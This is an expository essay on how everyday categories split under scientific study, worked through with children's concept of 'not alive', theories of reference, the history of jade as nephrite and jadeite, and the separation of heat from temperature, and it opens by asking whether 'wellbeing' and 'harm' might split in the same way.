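# When science splits an everyday category, and whether harm and wellbeing could split too

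## What does it mean for a category to split?

Young children often use "not alive" for both the dead and the inanimate, which adults keep apart. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey describes her daughter puzzling over this at about three years and eight months. The girl observed that statues aren't alive and you can see them, but Grandpa is dead and you can't see him. When Carey explained that chairs were never alive and so cannot die, the girl became puzzled about tables and chairs too. By about the age of ten, children have replaced the mixed notion with two concepts, one for the dead and one for the inanimate.

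A split is a change like this, in which two or more categories replace one and explain and predict better than it did. Psychologists call this differentiation, and they call the earlier concept, which misses the difference, undifferentiated. Splits also happen to adults, usually when a science takes up an everyday category (or folk category), meaning a grouping that people use without scientific training. Jade turned out to be two minerals, the old notion of heat combined two quantities, and memory, diabetes and the gene have each split in a different way. Whether "wellbeing" and "harm" could also split is an open question. If they could, a person or a machine pursuing a goal stated in one of those words might learn enough to find that the word covers two things that call for different actions.

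### Four things that look like a split

Learning to tell dog breeds apart adds subcategories without splitting the category *dog*. A two-year-old who cannot distinguish collies, German shepherds, cocker spaniels and poodles has a coarser scheme than an adult, but, as Carey points out, the concept *dog* could well play the same role for both of them. *Learning Conceptual Change* makes the same distinction. New subcategories elaborate a structure and leave the general category intact, whereas after a differentiation the parent concept looks incoherent from the standpoint of the later theory. Its example is a notion of weight that mixes being heavy with being heavy for one's size. How heavy a lump of lead is depends on how much lead there is, while how heavy it is for its size is a ratio that is the same for a chip as for a brick. No single quantity covers both in the way that "dog" covers collies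 and poodles.

An ordinary change of belief is harder to rule out. Someone who learns that whales are mammals has corrected a mistake about whales, and the philosopher Saul Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, sees no need to suppose that the biologist and the layman have different concepts of a fish. In one of Carey's anecdotes, a four-year-old agreed that pigeons have baby pigeons and dogs have baby dogs. When asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small, helpless creatures that need bigger ones to look after them, and that small worms are no more helpless than large ones. When his mother pressed him, he allowed that you could call short worms babies, but said that you might then as well call small rocks baby rocks.

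The anecdote could mean that he has a different concept of a baby, or that he has the adult concept and an odd belief about worms. Carey concedes this, and holds that only a study of the whole surrounding set of concepts can decide. She has more evidence about "not alive". When researchers asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, the children named George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters and fairies, but not tables or chairs. In 1940, Russell and Dennis repeated Jean Piaget's interviews, in which children under six or seven say that things like the sun, bicycles and the wind are alive, but they changed the question. They told children that a cat is alive but is dead if it gets run over, and then asked whether a car is alive or dead. The question makes no sense to an adult, because a car is not the sort of thing that could be dead. The children's answers were indistinguishable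 from those in the standard interview. Children who had the adult concept of life and were merely wrong about cars should have found the new question strange, so this is fairly good evidence that they had a different concept. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) draws the same conclusion about preschoolers who insist that cars are alive.

An undifferentiated concept also differs from a word that is merely ambiguous. "Bank" applies to riversides and to lenders, but nobody ever had one concept that mixed them or expected facts about rivers to hold for lenders. With an undifferentiated concept, people do carry conclusions across. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley called various gases and other substances "dephlogisticated". Carey, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, stresses that the single label mattered to Priestley, because in his theory all these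 substances shared an essential property that explained their other properties. A modern translator can write "oxygen" in one passage and "oxygen-enriched air" in another and get every reference right, but the result is what Kuhn called a disjointed text, because the reader can no longer see why the sentences belong together. A split may still leave an ambiguous word behind, as "not alive" is ambiguous for adults.

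Priestley's theory also supplies the standard example of a word that refers to nothing, "phlogiston", the principle that burning things were supposed to give off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts empty notions like this, such as demons and crystal spheres, with the notion of a weed. Weeds exist, but the category cuts across botanical kinds and depends on what gardeners want, so botany has no use for it. The philosopher Paul Griffiths makes a similar complaint about emotion, which he thinks lumps together automatic responses such as fear, more reflective states such as jealousy, and social constructions. Some writers have used "eliminativism" both for this complaint and for the claim that a thing does not exist. Ramsey finds this ironic, because they object to lumping different things together. His *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* calls the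 complaint "category dissolution".

A split category belongs with the dissolved categories because its word did refer to something, but that turned out to be more than one thing. In practice, the line between words that refer to something and words that refer to nothing can be unclear. Carey observes that "phlogiston", defined as the principle released in combustion, refers to nothing, while "dephlogisticated air", when used in a recipe for producing it, does refer to oxygen or oxygen-rich air.

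### Natural kinds and projection

The usual reason to expect a category to hold together is that it is a natural kind, meaning that its members share underlying features, so what people learn from some members holds for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the metal zinc as a standard example. The collection of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar is at the other extreme, because it is arbitrary. Culinary vegetables and altars fall in between, since those groupings are not arbitrary but reflect human interests. One shared property is not enough to make a kind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* gives the example of green things, which include the Venus flytrap, traffic lights and guacamole. Knowing that something is green reveals very little else about it.

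The working test is whether a category is projectible, meaning that observations of some members support predictions about the rest. The coins in my pockets fail this test. They may all be copper, but finding that some are does not support a prediction about the others, so I would have to check each one. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim uses jade to show how an unnoticed split affects such predictions. Two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade. Suppose that millions of observed pieces of jade were green, and that all of them turn out to have been jadeite. These observations support "jadeite is green" but not "nephrite is green", so they do not support "jade is green" in the way everyone had assumed, even though every piece was green jade.

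Kim's diagnosis is general. Suppose observations have confirmed that all Fs are G. Every F also belongs to the wider class of things that are F or H, whatever H may be. If the same observations confirmed that everything in the wider class is G, they would also confirm that all Hs are G, since the wider claim implies the narrower one. We could then learn about Hs without ever observing one. Kim thinks the inference fails because Fs and Hs are not similar in the right way. A category described with "or" can still support generalization when its parts are similar enough. Emeralds can be described as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds", and we can still generalize from one group to the other because they are alike in the respects that matter. This also explains how a mixed category can serve people well for centuries: predictions come out true as long as its parts happen to share the properties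 people care about.

Philosophers dispute whether there is one correct set of natural kinds. John Dupré holds that there are many legitimate ways of sorting the world, which cut across one another and serve different interests. For example, calla lilies and canna lilies are lilies in ordinary speech but do not belong to the genus *Lilium*. The definition of a split does not depend on settling this dispute, because it requires only categories that explain and predict better. Which categories do so may still depend on what someone is trying to explain.

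### How a word can apply to a kind nobody understands

A word's extension is the set of things it applies to. Kripke and Hilary Putnam independently argued that samples fix the extension of a word like "gold". On an older view, the extension is whatever fits a description that speakers associate with the word, such as "a yellow metal". For Kripke, gold is the substance found in almost all of some original batch of items, and pyrites is not gold however well it matches the description. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam imagines a Twin Earth whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. He argues that in 1750 "water" already applied to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even though nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart and a speaker on Earth might have shared every belief with a double on Twin Earth. Each speaker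 meant the same liquid as the stuff in the local lakes, and later science had to find out what makes something the same liquid. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, had already made the point with lemons and acids. Calling something an acid suggests that some shared nature accounts for its sour taste, but leaves chemists to discover what that nature is.

This account makes splits puzzling because it relies on the samples sharing one nature, and sometimes they don't. Kripke's "almost all" lets speakers discard the odd piece of fool's gold. If the assumption of a single substance proves more radically wrong, he writes, people may declare that there are two kinds of gold, drop the term, or respond in some other way. Putnam considers an Earth on which H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful, and concludes that there would have been two kinds of water. Where the samples have a great many hidden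 structures, he thinks structure becomes irrelevant and superficial features determine what the word applies to. He believed that some diseases had turned out that way, with only a cluster of symptoms in common. He does not say how many structures there must be before superficial features determine what the word applies to, rather than the category splitting into several kinds.

Even a uniform sample belongs to many kinds at once. A lump of iron is iron, a metal and a particular mixture of isotopes, so pointing to it doesn't settle which kind the speaker named. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Putnam answered that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important properties, and that importance is relative to interests. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, takes this to be the real division between two philosophers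 whom others routinely treat as a pair, since Kripke relies on essence where Putnam relies on interests. The preprint *Externalism without Essentialism* objects that by making kinds relative to interests Putnam gives up the general notion of "same substance" that his Twin Earth argument needs. The disagreement affects what a split is. If Kripke is right, investigators discover that the samples had two natures all along. If Putnam is right, they still discover real differences, but how much those differences matter depends partly on what people want the category for, so a category might split for chemists and stay whole for cooks.

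### Deep splits, mergers and properties that become relations

Some splits go deeper than others. Carey places conceptual differences on a continuum, and she counts a split as deep when the undifferentiated parent concept plays no role in the later theory. The child's "not alive" meets this criterion because adult biology has no use for a concept that covers both George Washington, who is dead, and a table, which never lived. Carey argues that the old concept of heat meets it too. But the criterion only concerns theories, and a concept that has dropped out of every science can still be used in daily life, as "weed" is.

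Carey lists two other types of conceptual change besides differentiation. In a merger, which she calls coalescence, categories that people had thought distinct prove to be one. Aristotle separated natural motion, such as the fall of a stone, from violent motion, such as the flight of a thrown one, but later physicists found no such difference. The other type turns a simple property into a relation. With Newton, weight changed from a property that a body had in itself to a relation between that body and another, such as the Earth. This change doesn't require a second category, but a statement about weight is now incomplete unless it mentions the other body.

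Splits and mergers tend to happen together. Preschool children think of animals as things that act and of plants as inactive, rather like rocks, and the idea of a plant eating or breathing is a kind of nonsense to them. By age ten, they have merged animals and plants into a single category of living things. Over the same years, they learn to separate the dead from the inanimate. Carey traces both changes to a new theory of the body as a machine that must keep itself going. When splits and mergers coincide, nobody can translate the old vocabulary into the new one word for word. Kuhn calls this local incommensurability. Historians can still understand old theories, and parents their children, by learning the other language.

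### Four questions for every case

The histories of jade, heat, memory, disease and the gene differ a good deal, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What held the category together? It may have been a common appearance, a common use, or a theory in which one label did explanatory work.
2. What evidence broke it? Having one word where later speakers have two proves little. Carey notes that earlier speakers may have lacked one of the two concepts altogether, or may have had both and wrongly believed that the two quantities always rise and fall together.
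3. What replaced it? There may be two successors or many, and the parent may survive as a heading above them or drop out of the theory.
4. What happened to the word? Speakers can keep it for everything it used to cover, narrow it to one successor, or stop using it. What it had referred to in the meantime is a further matter, on which theories of reference disagree.

Later sections put the same four questions to wellbeing and harm.

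## Is jade one stone or two?

Many philosophers know jade from a short passage that Putnam published in 1975. He wrote that the word applies to two minerals, although the Chinese "do not recognize a difference", and that two quite different microstructures produce the same textural qualities. He was right about the chemistry, but Chinese buyers had a separate name for the newer stone long before a European chemist analysed it. The English word "jade" began as a name for a stone from Mexico and Central America.

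### Why both stones are so hard to break

A mineral has a definite crystal structure and a composition that varies only within limits, while a rock is an aggregate of mineral grains. Nephrite is a rock. It consists mainly of tremolite and actinolite, which belong to the amphibole family of minerals. Jadeite is a mineral of the pyroxene family, and the rock that carvers work is properly jadeitite, though most people call the rock jadeite as well. The archaeologist Gina Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, compares the two rocks:

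| | Nephrite | Jadeitite |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of the main mineral | Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂ | NaAlSi₂O₆ |
| Silicate structure | double chains | single chains |
| Density (g/cm³) | 2.9–3.01 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6–6.5 | 6–7 |
| Crystals | matted fibres | interlocking blocks or fans |

A piece of jadeitite is therefore about 10 to 24 per cent heavier than a piece of nephrite of the same size. Neither stone is exceptionally hard on the Mohs scale, which measures resistance to scratching and on which quartz scores 7. Both are unusually tough, meaning that they resist breaking. *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History (AMNH), describes a hammer blow as a convenient field test because both stones usually survive it.

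Nephrite and jadeitite are tough for different reasons. In nephrite, the minerals first crystallise as fibres, which mechanical forces then twist together at 400 to 500°C, much as wool mats into felt. Tremolite with the right formula but no felting does not count as nephrite, so chemistry alone doesn't define even this half of jade. Jadeitite's crystals interlock without felting. Both stones are hard to chip into shape, so carvers have to grind them slowly with abrasives, but they can cut very thin and intricate forms with little risk of breaking them. Both are also hard enough to take a fine polish.

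But Putnam's claim that the two minerals have the "same textural qualities" is too strong. Barnes describes nephrite as silky and jadeitite as blocky. The gemologist Richard Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, contrasts the waxy lustre of Chinese nephrite with the almost glassy lustre of fine jadeite.

### Damour's analyses

The French chemist Alexis Damour separated the two stones in papers of 1846 and 1863. In the first, he studied a white piece that had been cut in India, probably from Chinese stone. Mineralogists already sorted jade into three types by appearance, and the chemists Karsten and Rammelsberg had disagreed in their analyses of this type. *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), a campaigning history of jade's names, quotes Damour's conclusion that the white stone was closest to tremolite in composition, density, hardness and melting behaviour.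 He took the stone for a single mineral because it looked so uniform.

In 1860, British and French troops sacked the Summer Palace outside Beijing, and bright green carvings began to arrive in Paris. In 1863 Damour reported that this green jade differed from white jade in more than colour. He named it *jadéite* and left white jade among the amphiboles. He also assigned jadeite to the wrong family, the wernerites, and mineralogists took decades to move it to the pyroxenes. The distinction between the two jades still held, because it required only that jadeite not be an amphibole.

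Europeans confused the two stones in Chinese carvings only briefly. Damour's green samples reached Paris only after the expedition of 1860, and he distinguished them from the white stone within three years. But an older import had also been jadeite, and the word "jade" had come with it.

### A name from Mexico on a stone from China

In the sixteenth century, Spaniards in Mexico and Central America found a green stone that Nahuatl speakers called *chalchihuitl*. Nicolás Monardes, a physician in Seville who never crossed the Atlantic, wrote in 1565 that people there wore it against kidney disease, and he called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin". Liu and colleagues looked for direct evidence that the Aztecs used it as a medicine and found none. A Latin translation turned the name into *lapis nephriticus*, from the Greek for kidney. In French, the Spanish name became *l'ejade*, which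 appears in Vincent Voiture's letters of 1633, after a Mlle Paulet sent him such a stone in the hope that it might cure him. Writers who did not know the word then split it wrongly, as *le jade*.

By the middle of the seventeenth century, the American supply had disappeared. According to AMNH, Europeans forgot the material but kept the name, and applied it to nephrite carvings from China. Ian Hacking's *The Contingencies of Ambiguity* (2007) traces the Latin name into mineralogy. The Swedish geologist Axel von Cronstedt turned it into *Nephrit* in 1758, and it then entered the standard German classification. Hacking thinks the mineralogists probably had samples of nephrite by then.

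Both European names for the Chinese stone originally referred to a different stone. In 1866 the American geologist Raphael Pumpelly noticed that the Mexican stone appeared to be the same mineral as the green jade that the Chinese prized most. Damour, who had already split Chinese jade into two minerals, confirmed in 1881 that one of them, jadeite from Burma, was mineralogically identical to the old Mesoamerican stone. By luck, the name "jadeite" had gone to the stone that the Spaniards had named for the loin, while "nephrite", which comes from the word for kidney, had stayed with a stone that never had anything to do with kidneys.

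### *Yu* and feicui

The Chinese word *yu*, which English speakers translate as "jade", is much broader than the English word. It covers nephrite, agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other stones that are attractive, tough enough to carve and able to take a polish. One of the traditional "four great jades" is turquoise, and another is a rock made mostly of feldspar and zoisite. Barnes suggests that *yu* means something like "valuable stone".

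The geologist Wen Guang held that *yu* had originally meant only tremolite and had broadened until it was meaningless. He and Jing Zhichun analysed 268 Neolithic pieces that excavators had reported as jade. Barnes recounts that 204 of them (76 per cent) were nephrite, and the rest came from 21 other rocks and minerals. Every piece they tested from the earliest northeastern sites was nephrite, so Wen and Jing concluded that people there could already tell it from other stones. This is good evidence that those people preferred nephrite, but weak evidence of what *yu* originally meant, because modern excavators applied the label "jade" and the makers left no writing.

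Jadeite came late to China, from Burma. It may have arrived as early as the thirteenth century, but the amounts were small for a long time. According to Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026), Chinese writers tried about ten names for it between roughly 1475 and the end of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Most of the names referred to its colour, and several were compounds of *yu*, such as *lüyu*, "green jade". In 1719 the historian Ni Tui, writing in Yunnan, the province that borders Burma, became the first to call it *feicui*, after the kingfisher. He listed it with the blue stones under *baoshi*, the heading for rubies and sapphires, rather than under *yu*.

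The trade grew quickly from the 1760s, and Barnes dates commercial imports to the years after 1784. Near the end of the century, the scholar Ji Yun recalled a time when people had not considered feicui from Yunnan to be jade. He wrote that it now cost far more than genuine jade, meaning the nephrite of Xinjiang. He and the buyers who paid those prices plainly recognised a difference between the two stones.

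### What the history does to the philosophers' example

Putnam's conclusion that there are two kinds of jade does not depend on the Chinese having been unaware of the difference. But his comparison of jade with water on an imagined Earth that has two kinds of water is poor, because Chinese traders had sorted the two stones by source, colour and price before anyone knew their chemistry.

The Mexican origin of the name creates more difficulty for the idea that original samples settle what a word applies to. The first samples of "jade" were jadeite. If they had fixed the word's application permanently, Damour's 1881 result would have shown that the nephrite carvings in European collections were false jade, but nobody seems to have concluded this. A defender could reply that Europeans had by then used Chinese carvings as samples of jade for two centuries, so the relevant samples had changed.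 That seems right to me, but then which samples count depends on the word's later history as well as its first use.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte offers a different explanation in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). He argues that a word like "jade" can be vague in a way people notice only when something new turns up. Before the new stone arrived, nothing in people's use of the word determined whether it would count, so they made the word more precise by decision rather than discovery. The Chinese record supports the claim about vagueness quite well. Within about a century, writers treated the Burmese stone as a kind of *yu*, as a gem to be listed with rubies, and as something other than genuine jade.

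"Decision" fits less well, because nobody in that record ruled on the matter. The court liked bright green stones, their prices rose, and usage gradually followed. Damour came closer to making a decision in 1863, when he could have reserved "jade" for the white stone but named the green one "jadeite", which still marked it as a kind of jade. Even then, he was settling the use of a French word that had been applied to stones from Mexico before stones from China. If the American supply had lasted, Europeans might well have kept "jade" for jadeite and found another word for the carvings from China.

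Kim's point that "jade" is not projectible does not depend on any of this, and it holds for density as well as for colour. Suppose a dealer measures a thousand pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, finds that each has a density of at least 3.3, and concludes that all jade is at least that dense. The next piece is nephrite, with a density of 2.95. Another ten thousand measurements from the same mines would not have prevented the mistake, because none of them would have been of nephrite.

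Suppose the dealer tests toughness instead. All thousand pieces survive the hammer, the dealer predicts that the next piece will too, and the nephrite does survive. I don't think this is quite luck, though Kim could say it is, since nephrite's toughness comes from matted fibres and jadeite's from interlocking blocks. Carvers valued these stones because they could cut them finely without breaking them, so any stone called jade has in effect already passed the test. The category supports predictions about properties that people selected for, such as toughness and polish, but not about properties like density that played no part in the selection. This is probably why carvers and jewellers have never needed to give up the word.

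### Jadeite splits again

Damour's "jadeite" has also turned out to contain more than one mineral. In 1930 the mineralogist Alfred Lacroix pointed out that it was a rock, which he called jadeitite, and that the mineral jadeite made up a varying share of it. Gemologists did not change their practice. In 1984 one of them found a second pyroxene, kosmochlor (NaCrSi₂O₆), in Burmese jade, and in 1998 others found a third, omphacite, which also contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Some laboratories began to report "omphacite jade" separately from "jadeite jade".

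The boundaries between jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor are much less clear than the one between nephrite and jadeite. Jadeite turns green when chromium replaces some of its aluminium, and with enough chromium it becomes kosmochlor. Liu and colleagues describe a continuous series linking the three minerals, which also grow into one another in grains that can be smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. One vivid green stone about a centimetre long gave the infrared spectrum of jadeite on top, of omphacite underneath and of a mixture at the side. Electron images of its surface suggested that it was mostly omphacite, with small veins and patches of jadeite. Franz and colleagues (2014) had proposed testing at least twenty points on each stone and naming it after the most abundant mineral. Their critics point out that a necklace of a hundred beads would need at least two thousand tests.

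Liu and colleagues want the trade to drop these distinctions and call all pyroxene jade feicui. Hong Kong adopted that usage in 2016, and the Bangkok laboratory Lotus Gemology, which Hughes co-founded, removed "jadeite" from its reports on 1 July 2023. *Broken Bangle* advocates this change. Two of its authors have worked on Hong Kong's feicui standards, and its sponsors include a jade dealer, a carving studio and the Gemmological Association of Hong Kong, which promotes the standard internationally.

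Their case is partly sound. They are right that a rock should not share a name with a mineral, as Lacroix, who had no commercial interest, had already said and as Barnes also says. They are also right that no current test can establish the make-up of a whole mixed stone without cutting it, although they grant that most high-quality pieces look fairly uniform at the surface. But these points support "jadeitite" or "pyroxene jade" as much as "feicui". The arguments for the Chinese name in particular are that China buys most of the stone, that its traders already use the word, and that the word sounds better. Lotus Gemology also presents feicui as a name more than a thousand years old. The word is that old, and an eleventh-century writer did apply it to a jade vessel, but *Broken Bangle* concedes that the vessel was probably not pyroxene jade.

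This regrouping would restore a category that buyers had used all along. It would not be a scientific merger, because mineralogists would keep all three species. Liu and colleagues found that a court bead believed to date from the Qing dynasty was mainly omphacite, though older analyses would have classed it as jadeite.

### Two standards of value

Buyers still prize both nephrite and jadeite, but for different qualities. In Chinese nephrite, they pay most for a creamy near-white called "mutton fat". They prefer it as a river pebble, which has fewer hidden cracks than quarried stone and a stained skin that carvers can work into the design. In 2010 this stone sold for US$3,000 an ounce, more than gold. In jadeite, they look for an even, intense emerald green and high translucency. Hughes wrote in 2012 that most Chinese enthusiasts judge all jade, including nephrite, by that green. This is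 hard to reconcile with the price of mutton fat and with his remark that white stone was selling for nearly as much as jadeite.

The mineral alone doesn't make a piece valuable in either case. According to AMNH, most mined jadeite is of a grade used for bathroom tile. But some of the finest green stones test as mostly omphacite, and buyers judge them by colour and translucency, as they do the rest.

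## How did one notion of heat become two quantities?

If you pour a cup of water at 80°F into a cup at 100°F, you get two cups at 90°F, not 180°F. The amounts of heat do add up, so the two cups together have as much heat as the first plus the second. Physicists call a quantity extensive if it adds up like this, as volume and weight do, and intensive if it doesn't. Carey, who gives this example, points out that heat and temperature are therefore different types of quantity, and that modern physics has no broader concept covering both. Each also helps to define the other. For example, a calorie is the heat that raises one gram of water by 1°C.

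Heat and temperature can't be sorted into separate piles like nephrite and jadeite, because every warm body has both. To tell them apart, someone had to find a case where one changed without the other, or where the two changed in different proportions. In *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, published in 1803 after his death, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black describes finding two such cases around 1760. He also accuses earlier writers of confusing the quantity of heat in a body with the heat's strength or intensity.

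### What the first thermometers separated

Thermometers date from the early seventeenth century, and people first used them to separate temperature from how warm a thing feels. *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (Norsen, 2010) gives the example of blocks of metal and wood left outside on a winter night. In the morning they have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo reported that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. In 1710 an experimenter blew air from a bellows onto a thermometer and the reading did not change, although moving air feels cool.

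Norsen argues that the first thermometer makers could build the instrument without already having the concept of temperature because they thought they were measuring felt warmth. This caused no trouble as long as they compared similar things, such as two glasses of water or the breath of two patients. When they compared different kinds of things, the readings conflicted with their sensations, and he argues that they formed the concept of temperature by working through those conflicts.

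But a good thermometer is not enough to distinguish temperature from the amount of heat. The Accademia del Cimento, a small group that met in Florence from 1657 to 1667, had the best thermometers of its time. According to Fenby's *Heat* (1987), Grand Duke Ferdinand II of Tuscany, one of the group's two Medici founders, had invented the sealed liquid-in-glass type. The thermometers in the group's 1667 book, *Saggi di naturali esperienze fatte nell’Accademia del cimento*, were alcohol-filled glass spheres with long tubes. Their makers marked the levels for snow and for summer heat and divided the interval into 100 parts. Ferdinand used them to record the weather and to regulate incubators for hens' eggs.

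The members, who called themselves the Experimenters, weighed hot and cold objects to find out whether heat has mass. Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes a session in which they used a thermometer to test whether a mirror reflects the cold of ice as it does the heat of embers. They also noticed that a thermometer in sunlight soon settles at a steady reading, and explained that it was gaining as much heat as it was losing.

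### Three explanations for one word

In 1935 the historians McKie and Heathcote claimed that nobody before Black had differentiated heat from temperature. Earlier writers had only one word for both, but this is weak evidence for the claim, and Carey distinguishes three states of mind that could explain the single word.

1. One of the concepts may be missing. People may think about how hot things are and have no notion of an amount of heat.
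2. People may have both concepts and wrongly believe that the two quantities are perfectly correlated, so that a fixed amount of heat always raises a fixed mass by the same number of degrees. They could then use either quantity as a rough stand-in for the other.
3. People may have a single undifferentiated concept, with some features of heat and some of temperature.

All three possibilities could produce the same sentences, so Carey looks at how the Experimenters used the concept in their explanations. If they had no notion of an amount of heat, "heat" should function as temperature in every explanation. If they had both notions and believed the two were perfectly correlated, they should treat the correlation as a fact about the world and distinguish the two where it plainly fails, as when the masses differ. If they had one mixed concept, "heat" should function as temperature in one explanation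 and as an amount in another, without anyone noticing the change.

Marianne Wiser and Carey applied this test to the Experimenters in *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983). They found a model they called "source-recipient", in which a hot or cold source acts on a recipient and the investigator studies the effect. Heat in this model had both a strength as a cause, like an amount of heat, and an intensity as a quality, like temperature. The Experimenters related mechanical effects to a single variable, "degree of heat". According to Carey, a modern reader can tell from context that this sometimes meant temperature and sometimes amount of heat. The Experimenters did not measure the two separately or, unlike Black, look for a relation between them.

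Their explanation of the thermometer in sunlight compares how much heat goes in with how much comes out, which counts against the idea that they were missing a concept. It is harder to rule out that they falsely believed the two quantities always rise together. People who were sure of this would have had no reason to measure both, so the belief would also explain the lack of separate measurements.

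Some trials that the Accademia made in 1667 and left out of its book provide better evidence. Fenby describes them as the earliest heat measurements of their kind known to him. To determine "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", the Experimenters added molten tin to water and measured how far the water warmed. They did the same with iron hot enough to ignite sulphur. But a ladleful of molten tin warms a basin of water more than a spoonful at the same temperature does, because the rise depends on the amount of heat the tin gives up. The Experimenters wanted to measure its degree. Someone who had both concepts would have seen that the weights of tin and water mattered. Fenby doesn't mention any allowance for them, and if there was none, the trial is a good example of one concept being used for both the degree and the amount of heat.

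### McCarthy's question

Wiser and Carey wrote that when only one substance was involved, it did not matter whether one thought of a mixture as exchanging heat, temperature or something with properties of both. In a letter to Carey, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) granted that with one substance there is no need to distinguish temperature from heat per unit of mass, but he objected that nobody can make sense of mixing unequal amounts without both an extensive and an intensive quantity. Everyone knows that a little cold water hardly cools a lot of hot water, so he asked, "How then did they manage to remain confused?"

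He is right about the arithmetic. Suppose that someone adds one cup of water at 40°F to nine cups at 140°F. The mixture settles at 130°F:

(1 × 40 + 9 × 140) ÷ 10 = 130

If you mixed nine cups of cold water with one cup of hot water, the mixture would settle at 50°F. A rule that used only the two temperatures would give the same answer whatever the amounts. To get the right answer, you have to multiply each temperature by the amount of water at that temperature, and the product is an extensive quantity.

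The Experimenters seem to have escaped this problem because they did not do that sum. Measured mixtures of one liquid at two temperatures became common only in the eighteenth century, and Fenby reports that many of them were checks on thermometers. The source-recipient model also focused on what happened to the recipient, whereas the problem appears only when someone compares the source's loss with the recipient's gain. The Experimenters had other aims too, and a question such as whether a mirror reflects cold did not require measured mixtures. In *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, Boschiero uses their unpublished letters and manuscripts to argue that they built only experiments they could interpret in support of their own natural philosophies.

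The mixed concept could probably account for the everyday fact that a little cold water has little effect. If "heat" and "cold" include the strength of a source, then a small cup of cold water is a weak source of cold, and a large one is stronger. That explanation is good enough until someone asks how much stronger. This is a conjecture about what the Experimenters would have thought, but it would explain why the fact did not expose the confusion, although McCarthy expected it to.

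McCarthy asked because he believed that all concepts outside mathematics are confused to some extent. Intelligent programs must therefore be able to use confused concepts, and to amend them when they detect the confusion or someone points it out. He wanted to know how much one can do with a confused concept and which signs show that it is confused.

McCarthy's own example was an imaginary law against attempting to bribe a public official. Courts apply it for twenty years before lawyers think of three defences. One client offered money to an official without knowing that he was an official. Another offered $5,000 to the commissioner of motor vehicles, whose term had just expired. A third advertised in the *Criminal Gazette* for any official who could fix a drunk-driving conviction, and perhaps no official could. The wording of the law does not settle these cases. Nobody had noticed because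 the briber ordinarily knows who the official is, and the official is in office. Lawyers and philosophers already knew how to resolve such ambiguities. McCarthy wanted instead to express in formal logic the state of mind of people who had not yet noticed them, in a way that did not require noticing them. He wrote that he thought he knew how, but he didn't explain the method in the letter.

### Mercury and water

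By the time Black took up the subject, investigators knew that objects left together in an unheated room all come to the same thermometer reading. The Dutch physician and chemist Herman Boerhaave concluded that equal volumes of them must contain equal quantities of heat. Pieter van Musschenbroek agreed, writing that a cubic foot of gold, one of air and one of feathers contain the same quantity of fire. Others supposed that the heat needed to warm a body by a given number of degrees was proportional to its quantity of matter. On that view, mercury should need more than 13 times as much heat as an equal volume of water, because it is more than 13 times as dense.

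In the 1720s Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, the thermometer maker, had mixed mercury and water at Boerhaave's request. Black explains the result using round numbers. Water at 100 degrees is mixed with an equal measure of mercury at 150. If both liquids were water, the mixture would settle at 125. With mercury it settles at 120, so the mercury has cooled by 30 degrees and the water warmed by only 20.

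Black takes it that the heat the water gained is exactly the heat the mercury lost. Let *w* be the heat that warms one measure of water by one degree, and *m* the heat that does the same for mercury. Then:

20 × *w* = 30 × *m*

*m* ÷ *w* = 20 ÷ 30 = 2/3

Mercury therefore needs two thirds as much heat as an equal volume of water to warm by the same amount. Black called this property a substance's "capacity" for heat, now called heat capacity. The ratio also predicts the temperature of other mixtures. If equal volumes are mixed with the water at 150 and the mercury at 100, the mixture settles at 130, because the water cools by 20 degrees while the mercury warms by 30. Three measures of mercury should have the same capacity as two of water (3 × 2/3 = 2), and a mixture in those proportions does settle at 125, whichever liquid is hotter.

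A single quantity cannot describe these results if heat is conserved. If "heat" means both what the thermometer shows and what passes from one liquid to the other, then in the first mixture the mercury loses 30 units and the water gains only 20, so 10 units have vanished. In the reversed mixture the water loses 20 and the mercury gains 30, so 10 units have appeared. Black assumes conservation here without proving it, so one could deny it instead. But then heat would have to vanish or appear depending on which liquid was hotter, and in three-to-two mixtures it would have to do so in exactly the amounts that bring the result to 125. With two quantities, one ratio accounts for all of these cases.

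The result also contradicts both older rules. The table shows the final temperature each rule predicts for a mixture of equal measures of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 degrees.

| Rule for the heat needed per degree | Final temperature |
|---|---|
| Proportional to quantity of matter (mercury 13, water 1) | about 146 |
| Proportional to volume (mercury 1, water 1) | 125 |
| Black's ratio (mercury 2/3, water 1) | 120 |

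Boerhaave saw from Fahrenheit's result that heat is not distributed in proportion to quantity of matter, and concluded that it must be distributed in proportion to volume. Black found this conclusion "very surprising", because the same experiment contradicts it too.

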